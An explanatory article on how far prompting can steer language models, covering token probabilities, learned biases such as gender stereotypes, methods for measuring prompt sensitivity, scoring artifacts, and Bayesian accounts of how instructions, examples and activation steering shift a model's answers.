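# How far prompting can steer a language model, and the limits set by its training

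## What a prompt changes in a trained model and what it leaves alone

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one, and people usually change an assistant's behaviour by changing what they write to it. The *prompt* is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the user's question and any hidden instructions, examples and earlier conversation. Changing the prompt takes little effort and no access to the model's internals, but it leaves the model itself unchanged, which limits what rewording can achieve.

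A short, clear instruction may work for one behavior and fail for another. Any current assistant will comply with "Answer in French", but "When you write about a nurse, be equally likely to make the nurse a man or a woman" may well fail. Without such an instruction, male nurses can be rare. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) collected 201 short love stories about a nurse from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, without mentioning gender in the request. Three other models judged the stories, and the average score for "the nurse is male" was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

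Part of the explanation is that a single reply shows whether the model followed the request for French, while the nurse request concerns proportions across many stories. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this difference without the social content. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, always to output 5, and it did. When they asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, it gave A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it gave B instead, so the instruction affected the output but didn't produce the requested split. Yet the same model wrote out the 70/30 split correctly when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply. Newer models had mixed results. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer 77% of the time on the 70/30 request, which is close, but 94.5% of the time on a request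 for a 50/30/20 split. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one answer every time on both. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports similar trouble in five models with the simplest case, a choice between two options with a stated probability.

### From text to probabilities

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. To turn these scores into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The software *samples* one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen at each step. Rios-Sialer pictures this as a tree in which every branch is a possible next token. The prompt determines where in the tree the answer starts.

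The *weights* are the numbers inside the model, usually billions of them, that determine the scores a given text produces. A toy example with invented figures shows how the weights relate to the prompt. Suppose a model has only three words to choose from to fill the blank in "The nurse hung up ___ coat."

| Text before the blank | her | his | their |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse hung up" | 84.4% | 4.2% | 11.4% |
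| "Marcus came in from the night shift. The nurse hung up" | 11.4% | 84.4% | 4.2% |

The scores for the three words are 3, 0 and 1 in the top row and 1, 3 and 0 in the bottom row. The weights, which determine how the model turns text into scores, are the same in both rows. The scores differ only because the extra sentence changed the text, and deleting that sentence restores the top row's scores. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes prompting as conditioning a fixed predictor, and treats the added text as evidence on which the predictor updates its predictions.

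In Rios-Sialer's experiment, the male score was 0.023 when the story began "At the altar, the nurse and". Adding two words, "his partner", raised it to 0.867 with no change to the weights. The score didn't reach 1 because some continuations introduced a man named Marcus and made the nurse the woman he was marrying.

The arithmetic also helps explain why a prompt can get a model to answer in French more easily than it can get an even split between men and women. French words only need to outscore English ones by a comfortable margin, but an even split requires equal scores, so an instruction can fail by pushing too hard as well as too little. When two scores differ by *g*, the odds in favor of the higher one are *e* to the power *g* to one. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between GPT-4o's top two answers on requests for a mixture and found values from 3.75 to over 16. A gap of 14 means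 odds of about 1.2 million to one. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that divides all the scores before they are converted to probabilities, can in principle shrink such a gap, but turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of nearly 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

### Where the weights come from

Training sets the weights in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes a very large body of text, and each step adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a *base model*, which continues text competently but has little tendency to answer questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute releases the model after each step, and *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia,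 Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows it through all of them. Developers first train the base model on example instructions with good responses (about 2.1 million pairs for OLMo 3), then on pairs of responses with the better one marked, then with rewards on tasks where a program can check the answer.

Each stage of training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Jang and colleagues tested this by holding the prompt fixed and changing only the weights. They added varying amounts of the difference between a post-trained model's weights and its base model's weights to the base model. They then measured how far the outputs were from the requested mixture of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1 that is roughly the share of answers that would have to change to match it. For Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of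 it, and to 0.519 with 1.25 times the difference. Base models also miss the requested mixture, but much of the difficulty with an instruction like "be equally likely" comes from the same training that makes a model good at following one like "answer in French".

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them. *Fine-tuning* does this by training the model further for a particular purpose. *Activation steering* adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) consider both methods generally more effective than prompting, but they study prompting because most users can't use the other two.

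### What a prompt contains

An assistant's prompt usually has several authors. The developer or operator writes the *system prompt*, instructions that come before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. The user adds a request. Either of them can add *in-context examples*, which are worked cases of the task. For instance, a prompt might show three customer emails with the correct label under each, then a fourth without one. A "few-shot" prompt has a few such examples and a "zero-shot" prompt has none. Earlier turns of the conversation are also part of the prompt. All of this reaches the model as one long sequence of tokens, with markers between the parts, so any tendency to rank one author's instructions above another's has to come from training. OpenAI publishes the ranking it wants under the name Chain of Command.

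Stored memories add to the prompt and leave the trained model unchanged, though an assistant that recalls a user's camera can seem to have learned something. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the feature's sources. OpenAI explains that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones", much as custom instructions are. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of a new version of the feature, gives the example of a question about flash equipment for underwater photography. Without memory, the assistant replies with a general shopping list and warnings about compatibility, whereas with memory it recommends a specific trigger that fits the user's Sony camera and its housing.

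Two people who type the same words into ChatGPT are therefore often sending different prompts. A fair comparison of two wordings requires a temporary chat with personalisation off, because memories will otherwise affect the results. Chats can also affect the weights, but separately from memory, because OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on. Any effect would appear in a later model, so this doesn't explain how the current one recalls a camera.

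### Four kinds of learned bias

A *learned bias* here means any systematic tendency a model acquired in training, whether or not it involves prejudice. Four kinds matter for prompting, and they probably do not respond to the same instructions.

A model stereotypes when it ties a trait to a social group or role without a reason in the prompt, such as by making nurses women nearly every time. Stereotyped outputs don't have to match the real workforce, or even lean the traditional way overall. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found women in more than 80% of the generated stories for 35 of 106 occupations, and men in more than 80% for only five.

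Language models can make errors of judgement like those psychologists first documented in people. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, give the example of a model that prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", though the two are the same. A model may also show anchoring, giving a higher answer about how much of a budget to allocate if the question first asks whether the figure should exceed 74%. Their experiments trace such biases mainly to pretraining, though post-training changes how strongly they appear.

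Habits of style affect how a model writes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, almost always named the nurse in its stories Sarah. A reader of twenty such stories would notice the repetition, though it involves no error of fact or reasoning. The example also shows that the kinds overlap, because choosing "Sarah" settles the nurse's gender.

Frequent patterns can also lead a model to give a familiar answer instead of the one the prompt calls for. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls. When Jang and colleagues added "Do not pick 42", it stopped choosing 42 but still favored one number, returning 37 in 52% of calls. The popularity of 42 in jokes and programming examples is the likely explanation for the original preference, though their experiment does not establish this. Other models favored different numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time, while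 GPT-5.4's most common choice, 73, made up only 11% of its answers.

### Two meanings of "pattern-matching"

People often explain all of this by calling the model a pattern-matcher. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) calls language models "unparalleled pattern matchers" and suggests this may be good enough for simulating well-documented social behaviour. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) uses the idea as a criticism, arguing that what looks like reasoning may be retrieval of responses from training, triggered by surface features of the question. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people do much the same in everyday reasoning, and that this is sensible because most everyday problems are too open-ended and content-dependent for an abstract model to help.

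Two claims hide in the phrase, and someone can accept one without the other.

The weaker claim is that frequencies in the training data influence a model's answers. This is to be expected, since pretraining optimises a model to predict that data. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found a strong correlation between the gender balance of occupations in one pretraining dataset and in the outputs of a base model trained on it. It is less clear how far the influence extends. In OLMo 3, Gadhia and colleagues found that the first step of post-training multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31. Word counts would not have predicted this shift, because the data for that step held only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and its mentions of the 15 occupations in the study were mostly male. A proper test has to relate the frequency of an answer in training to its probability in the output, in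 finished assistants as well as base models.

A model can produce strings that nobody has ever written, so the stronger claim, that it can produce nothing beyond its training data, is literally false. The formula for its probabilities raises *e* to a power, which always gives a number greater than zero, so every possible string of tokens has some probability. A more useful question is whether a prompt can get a model to do something different in kind from everything it was trained on, or only to select and recombine. *The Riddle Riddle* cites findings that point towards a limit, such as that models trained on "A is B" often fail to produce "B is A". But such a failure shows one specific gap, and a system that relies on familiar patterns most of the time could still solve new problems. Testing for a general limit requires a task whose answer could not have been in the training data, and a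 check that a familiar answer would be wrong.

If only the weaker claim holds, a better prompt might overcome a model's tendency to follow a familiar pattern, but if the stronger one holds for some behaviour, no wording will produce that behaviour.

### Unwanted variation and wanted change

Any change of wording can change the probabilities, whether or not the writer intends it. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much results differ between wordings that mean the same thing. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) puts "You are a very helpful AI assistant" before multiple-choice questions, then replaces "helpful" with "useful", "smart" or "friendly". *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) rewrites prompts more extensively, by reorganising the syntax and substituting synonyms, or by recasting the instruction in a legal, academic or casual register. Whether two wordings count as equivalent depends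 on the task. Although "smart" and "friendly" are not synonyms, swapping them should not alter the answer to a chemistry question, but in a request for a letter of condolence it would change what the model is being asked to write.

*Steerability* is how far a prompt written to change a model's behaviour moves it from its default. To measure this, Miehling and colleagues put a set of questions to a model and record the distribution of its answers as a baseline. They then add instructions to the system prompt, such as a list of principles about being organised and thorough, and repeat the questions, one of which is whether the model would say that it takes a haphazard approach to tasks. They define steerability as how far the instructions can move the distribution of answers from the baseline.

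Both quantities measure a change in output after a change in text, but they differ in whether the writer wanted that change. A model whose output never depended on its prompt would score zero on both. A model can be sensitive to its prompt and still be hard to steer, and GPT-4o is an example. When Jang and colleagues asked it for a stated mixture of answers, the average distance from the target was 0.52, and it was still 0.52 when the prompt explicitly named the bias. They also had the model answer opinion-survey questions in the role of various Americans, and it tended to repeat a single answer for each person. When they shuffled the options, rephrased the questions and moved the description of the person around in the prompt, without telling the model to vary its answers, the distance from the real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36.

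## Measuring how much the wording matters

When someone adds "please" to a prompt and gets a better answer, the word may have helped. But the model samples its answers, so the original prompt might have produced the same answer on another try. Telling these explanations apart requires repeated runs of each wording, a scoring method that recognises a correct answer in any form, and an estimate of how much the scores would differ if the wording had no effect. Much of the published disagreement about prompt sensitivity comes from studies that lack one of these.

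### Setting up a fair comparison

To measure how much the wording matters, a researcher can write several prompts that ask for the same thing and run each one many times, in a new conversation every time. The researcher then scores each answer by its meaning and compares the spread of scores between wordings with the spread that chance would produce.

It is hard to reword a question without changing its meaning. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write nine rewordings of each of 11,469 trivia questions. One rewording changed "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" to a question about the "geographical location" where they meet. The answer key still listed Khartoum, but "a confluence in Sudan" is a fair reply to the new question. One way to check a rewording is to consider whether the person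 who asked the original question would accept every correct answer to the new one.

Repeated runs are needed even at temperature 0. At that setting the software should always pick the highest-scoring token, but *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which identical requests got different answers, including on hosted services that users would expect to be deterministic.

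Refusals need to be counted separately from answers, because a model that refuses a question every time gives perfectly consistent output that doesn't show how stable its answers are. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) records the spread as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers. For each model and question, it also compares the standard deviation over ten random seeds with one wording to the standard deviation over 30 wordings, a design worth copying.

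### How large a gap chance produces

Suppose ten wordings make no difference, and the model answers correctly 70% of the time with every one of them. Someone who doesn't know this runs each wording 25 times. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 25) ≈ 0.092,

or about 9 percentage points. For ten independent draws from a bell curve, the distance from highest to lowest averages 3.08 standard errors, so the best and worst wordings will differ by about 28 points. Typically the best will score around 84% and the worst around 56%. On a fresh set of runs the "best" wording would fall back to about 70%, which is why a winning prompt needs a retest before anyone adopts it.

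| Runs per wording | Standard error (points) | Expected gap between best and worst of ten (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.2 | 28 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 1,600 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

Halving the gap between the best and worst scores takes four times as many runs. Trying more wordings widens the gap. With 25 runs each, 30 equally good wordings would show a gap of about 37 points. The standard deviation of the scores doesn't grow with the number of wordings, so it is a better summary.

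It also allows a rough correction for chance. If the ten measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 12 points and chance contributes 9.2, subtracting the squares gives 144 − 84 = 60. The square root of 60 is about 8, so the wordings' true accuracies probably differ with a standard deviation of about 8 points, though an estimate from only ten wordings is shaky. A shuffle test needs no formula. It pools all 250 results, deals them at random into ten groups of 25, records the gap between the best and worst group, and repeats this a few thousand times. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for it.

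All this assumes that every run has the same chance of success, as it would if all 25 runs used one question. A benchmark has many questions, and a model tends to get most of them right every time or wrong every time. Giving every wording the same questions therefore produces less noise than the formula predicts. In a shuffle test, the shuffling should then happen within each question. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ChatGPT 4o on 570 questions, ten times in each of several tones. The ten "very polite" runs scored between 87.7% and 89.8%, a range of about 2 points, while the formula predicts about 4. The averages for the polite, very polite and sycophantic tones were 88.7%, 88.5% and 88.6%. They differed by at most 0.2 points, about a tenth of the range among the very polite runs.

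Studies without repeated runs can still report a useful upper limit on the effect of wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in correctness into question difficulty, wording and run-to-run variation. Its main analysis combines the last two, so it treats its figure for wording as an upper bound.

### When the scoring creates the sensitivity

The best-known evidence that trivial changes matter comes from Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023), who varied the formatting of prompts without changing the task. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest effect in that work was 76 percentage points. A difference that large could make a competent model look useless, and it helped establish the idea that language models are extremely sensitive to phrasing.

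Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording in such reports came from how the answers were scored. They tested four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six tasks were multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the graduate-level GPQA Diamond). The other three asked for free-form answers about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics (MATH) and facts (SimpleQA). The researchers used GPT-4o to paraphrase the prompts, giving 12 templates for each task.

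They then scored the results in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and counts the highest as its answer, regardless of what the model would write. This can go wrong if the model was about to write "The correct answer is B" and the scorer looks only at how likely each bare letter is to come next. In the second method, Gemini 2.0 Flash read the question, the correct answer and the model's written response, and judged whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning.

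On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, accuracy averaged 90% with a standard deviation of half a point. The paper also gives a best-to-worst range of 17 points under the judge, but twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the intended figure is probably 1.7. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On GPQA Diamond the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the template still affected how the models ranked.

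Conventional software can also be a remedy. On MATH, the conventional scorer already used software to check whether two expressions were mathematically equivalent, and the rankings correlated at 0.96 under both methods.

Judges can also add variation to the scores. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded its own ARC-Challenge answers, the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points across templates, compared with half a point when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

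Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each task under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. They take this as further evidence that templates have little effect, which is reasonable for average accuracy. But the other 27% of questions, and 48% on GPQA Diamond, were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. The averages stayed level because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Each template got one run at temperature 0, so some of these changes may be run-to-run noise, but wording can still matter more for a single hard question than the stable averages suggest.

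### A formatting failure that looks like lost ability

Better scoring can't recover an answer the model never gave. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found an example of this while checking an earlier claim that models answer better when software skips or repeats some of their internal layers. The original experiment's prompt asked for only the final answer to a maths problem, inside a formatting command that draws a box, with the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. In 43.8% of its outputs, Qwen3-8B copied the template with the placeholder still in it and gave no answer. Its accuracy on 10,000 problems was 22.1%.

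They then added one worked example to the prompt, "What is 1+1?", with a boxed 2 as the answer. Copying fell to 0.02% of outputs and accuracy rose to 33.7%. Since the example contains no mathematics that would help with the other problems, the earlier low score was partly due to a misunderstanding about the format. Qwen3-8B still did poorly on these problems. It was right in only about a quarter of the cases where it had previously copied, if its performance on the rest stayed the same.

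Other models failed at the same prompt in a different way. The experiment cut off every output after 50 tokens, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.5% because it usually started explaining its reasoning and ran out of space before it reached the box. The worked example raised its score to 34.8%, although 38.6% of the outputs still had no boxed answer. The length limit mattered even more on the hardest fifth of the problems, where raising it to 1,024 tokens increased accuracy from 5.6% to 37.0%. Neither problem affected Llama-3.2-3B much, and the worked example barely changed its score (19.4% before, 19.2% after).

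The mistake affected the earlier research. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the system for choosing which layers to run had improved scores in the original set-up only by correcting the format of the answers. Once the prompt corrected the format, the system's top choice was always to run the model normally. Reading twenty raw outputs before calculating any averages would catch most failures of this kind.

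### Effects that remain

A study by Su and colleagues seems to contradict *Flaw or Artifact?*, which came out the same year. They placed worked examples before each question and changed only the character between the examples, trying 30 options such as a comma, a hash sign and a line break. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.0% with a line break and 33.7% with an ampersand. The gap between the best and worst character was 23.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o's score ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign.

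Chance can't explain gaps this large. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so 30 equally good characters would differ by less than 2 points.

The scoring method may explain much more of the effect. For the open models, Su and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options, the method that Hua and colleagues say exaggerates sensitivity. GPT-4o's interface didn't supply those probabilities, so Su and colleagues extracted its answers with a text-matching rule, after finding that the standard rule misread its output. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44% on ARC-Challenge in their study, and 83% when *Flaw or Artifact?* scored it with a judge. The prompts also differed, but it seems unlikely that a separator made the model lose half its knowledge of school science. Testing the 30 characters again with a judge would show how much of the effect is real.

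Some of this sensitivity probably comes from the model itself rather than from how its answers are scored. Su and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B a lookup task, in which it had to find a key among the examples and return the matching value. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Compared with a space, a line break raised a measure of the model's attention to the correct key by 25%. That measure tracks how the model processes the prompt, so a rigid answer-matcher can't have caused the difference. Simply stating in the prompt which character separated the examples raised Llama-3.1-70B's average on a test of common sense from 52.2% to 77.8%. Not every model is this sensitive. After the team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on an ordinary instruction dataset, its MMLU scores differed by only 1.2 points across the 30 separators.

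Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, asked whether the stability of a model's answers under changes to the prompt depends on the kind of question. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three sets of factual questions and three sets about beliefs and values, including the World Values Survey. For each question and type of change, they scored stability as the share of prompt variants that produced the most common answer. A score of 1 means the answer never changed.

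| What changed | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout and spacing | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Overall, consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief questions. Swapping in synonyms had little effect on consistency for either kind, but reordering the options lowered it a lot. The option-order figures need some caution because Kamal and colleagues tracked the correct answer through the shuffling when there was one, but didn't make clear how they matched options for belief questions, which have no correct answer. If they compared letters, a model that kept the same opinion would have looked inconsistent. Without the option-order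 results, the averages are still about 0.91 and 0.86, so the difference between the two kinds of question doesn't depend on them. They converted relabelled answers back to a common form before comparing them, so a reply of "1" in place of "A" didn't count as a change. They used temperature 0 for all runs and didn't separately estimate run-to-run variation.

One plausible reason for the difference is that the model favors one answer more strongly on factual questions. If it assigns that answer a very high probability, a small shift in the scores won't change which answer comes first. On an opinion question, two answers may have nearly equal probabilities, and the same shift can reverse their order. This matters for studies that infer a model's political views from a single questionnaire.

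Longer written answers are harder to assess because they have no answer key. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* covers 12,000 instructions for tasks including coding, creative writing and maths, each in its original form and ten rewrites. Qwen-plus, an Alibaba model, answered every version once, and Grok-4-fast, from xAI, scored the answers from 1 to 100. Scores tended to vary less between versions for instructions with higher average scores, a relationship the paper calls a scaling law. A straight line relating the two accounted for 70% of the differences in average score.

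Occasional failures are a simpler explanation for at least part of the link between low averages and high variation, whether or not the wording caused them. If ten answers score 90 and one scores 20, the single failure lowers the average to 84 and raises the standard deviation to about 20. The judge also had instructions to use the full scale and to give different scores to answers with even subtle differences. Eleven answers to the same unchanged prompt would therefore also have received a spread of scores, but the study didn't include that comparison. Some of the rewrites also changed the request by making it vaguer or surrounding it with irrelevant information.

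The paper's second experiment is more useful to someone writing a prompt. An automated editor replaced general language with technical terms and added explicit directions. For example, it turned "fix the code" into a request to debug it against syntax standards. On coding tasks, the average score rose from 77.2 to 83.2 and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7. Creative writing also became more uniform, but its average score fell from 78.9 to 72.6. Clearer instructions seem to help when the task has a definite goal, and to lower quality when part of the value comes from the model's freedom to choose.

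Most of these results are compatible. *Flaw or Artifact?* makes a good case that paraphrasing a prompt barely changes average accuracy on questions with definite answers, once answers are scored by meaning. Kamal and colleagues also found paraphrases fairly harmless. The larger effects in their study came from rearranging or relabelling the options and from questions without correct answers, neither of which the judge experiment examined closely. The results do conflict on formatting, where the 2023 results and the single-character study both report enormous effects. Those numbers are poor estimates of how much ability a model loses, but they still matter to anyone whose own software extracts answers by a rigid rule, because that software will run into the same failures.

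### Politeness and expert roles

Advice on prompting often recommends being polite, or telling the model that it is an expert. Ethan Mollick's group at the Wharton School tested politeness in the first of its Prompting Science Reports, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025). The group gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question in GPQA Diamond 100 times under every condition. One version of the prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question".

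GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions differed by as much as 60 points between the "please" version and the order. Some questions favoured "please" and others the order, and the differences balanced out across the whole test. Picking the most extreme questions exaggerates an effect, but with 100 independent runs per version, the largest difference expected from chance among the test's 198 questions would be only around 20 points in either direction. Politeness therefore seems to have real effects on particular questions, but nobody can predict their direction beforehand, and a general rule to say "please" won't raise accuracy.

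Removing the line that told the model how to format its response had a more consistent effect, lowering performance. The definition of success also mattered. When Meincke and colleagues required a correct answer in all 100 runs, most conditions barely beat random guessing.

Rudeness may have mattered more for older models. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which very rude prompts led to more mistakes from GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B. GPT-4's scores across eight levels of politeness ranged from 73.9% to 79.1% in no clear order. It scored 76.5% with the rudest prompt, which included "Answer this question you scumbag!", and 75.8% with the politest.

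Telling a model that it is an expert can lower its accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) compares answers with and without a description of the model as an expert. On MMLU, the descriptions reduced accuracy in all four subject areas, and shorter ones did less harm. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores longer answers out of 10, coding fell by 0.65 points, humanities by 0.20 and maths by 0.10. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so the two smaller drops could easily be noise. Still, these results don't support the idea that calling a model an expert gives it an expert's knowledge. A role may still help set the tone or level of an answer, and the paper also reports gains on safety tests.

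Describing the person who asks can have a much larger effect than rewording the question. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), Claude 3 Sonnet answered 12.2% of SimpleQA's questions correctly with no description of the user, 12.9% when the description suited the topic and 5.1% when it didn't. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, unsuitable descriptions lowered a model's accuracy by up to 55% relative to its original level, while suitable ones helped almost every model. The correct answers were the same in each case, but a description of the user changes the kind of conversation the model predicts. A fair comparison of two wordings therefore keeps personal details the same in both.

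### Tests on models from 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that are now old or small, and recent leading models look steadier on factual questions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked 20 such questions neutrally and with each of two irrelevant cues, running each version 20 times. For each question, a judge then received all 60 answers in random order, along with only the neutral version of the question, and grouped the answers that took the same position.

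The study measures spread with entropy, which is 0 when all the answers agree. In its units, an even split between two positions gives 0.69, and one dissenting answer out of 60 gives about 0.085. The total divides exactly into two parts:

total spread = spread due to the framing + spread within each framing.

If the neutral question always produced "yes" and one of the cues always produced "no", all the spread would be in the first part. If every version produced an even mix of the two answers, it would all be in the second. With only 20 runs per version, chance will usually put a little of the spread in the first part even when the framing has no effect.

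Every frontier model took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half of them did so on all 20. Their average total spread stayed below 0.08, so wording could have had little effect. The 20 factual questions don't show how the same models behave on opinions or long written answers, where the older models varied more. Models fine-tuned on narrow material were substantially less stable in the same test, so a company that uses its own fine-tuned model would need to test that model separately.

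## How instructions and examples shift the odds of an answer

An instruction, unlike an irrelevant cue, is meant to change the answer, but its effect depends heavily on how likely the behaviour was beforehand. Genewein and colleagues make this dependence precise by treating the prompt as evidence. Pretraining text includes recipes, court judgments and film reviews, and a model can predict all of them well only if it adjusts its predictions to the kind of text the opening lines suggest. On this Bayesian account, instructions and examples both make some ways of behaving more probable and others less.

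### Prior odds plus evidence

Let *c* be the behaviour someone wants, *c′* everything the model might do instead, and *x* the prompt. Bayes' rule then gives

log o(c|x) = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)].

On the left, o(c|x) is the odds of the behaviour given the prompt, meaning its probability divided by the probability of the alternatives. The first term on the right is the prior, which compares p(c) and p(c′), the probabilities before the prompt supplies any evidence. The second term is the evidence, which compares p(x|c), the probability of seeing this prompt where the behaviour follows, with p(x|c′), the probability of seeing it where something else follows. The logarithms are natural, so a log-odds of *L* converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−L).

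Suppose an instruction is worth 3 units of log-odds. It then multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, wherever they started.

| Probability without the instruction | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −9.2 | −6.2 | 0.2% |
| 1% | −4.6 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 20% | −1.4 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 50% | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 5.2 | 99.4% |

Someone who tries the sentence on a behaviour that already occurs half the time will think it decisive. If the behaviour occurs only 1% of the time without it, the sentence will fail in five attempts out of six and may seem useless, even though the evidence was equally strong in both cases.

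The same arithmetic can estimate a prompt's strength from its results. If the scores are treated as probabilities, the words "his partner", which raised the male-nurse score from 0.023 to 0.867, increased the natural log-odds by about 5.6 units.

The formula can't be wrong by itself, because some value of the evidence term will fit any change in the odds. It becomes testable only with a further claim, such as that the evidence grows in a regular way with the number of examples.

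### Adding examples one at a time

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tests that claim on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the model labels the sentiment of a sentence about finance as Positive, Neutral or Negative, but every example in the prompt rotates the labels so that none has its usual meaning. The model's prior strongly favors the usual meanings, and the task measures how many examples it takes to overcome that prior.

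If each example carried the same weight, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, *N*. Earlier work had found slower growth, so Bigelow and colleagues discount it:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α).

Here *b* is the prior log-odds, γ sets how much the examples count, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly additional examples lose value. With invented values of b = −4.6 (a 1% starting probability), γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence equals the square root of the number of examples.

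| Examples | Evidence | Probability of the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 2 | 7% |
| 9 | 3 | 17% |
| 16 | 4 | 36% |
| 25 | 5 | 60% |
| 36 | 6 | 80% |
| 64 | 8 | 97% |

As examples are added, the probability of the answer changes little at first, then rises rapidly and levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. If it starts at 1%, it reaches an even chance after 21 examples, so a person who gave up after four would wrongly conclude that examples don't work. If it starts at 0.01%, the distance to an even chance doubles in log-odds, and the number of examples needed quadruples to about 85.

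Bigelow and colleagues also applied activation steering at various strengths. Within a limited range, steering shifted the log-odds in proportion to its strength, and this shift added to the effect of the examples. In the invented case, steering that added 2 to the log-odds would cut the number of examples needed for an even chance from 21 to 7. Very strong steering didn't follow this pattern and moved the answers towards chance.

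For each model and task, the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sequences of examples, fitted the formula's four numbers, and predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit. With Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, predictions and results correlated at 0.98 on average across five sets of yes-or-no questions, each about a persona, such as someone who believes life has no meaning. The correlation was 0.96 on the rotated labels, which needed substantially more examples than the personas. On the persona questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama also reached 0.98 and often needed only a few examples.

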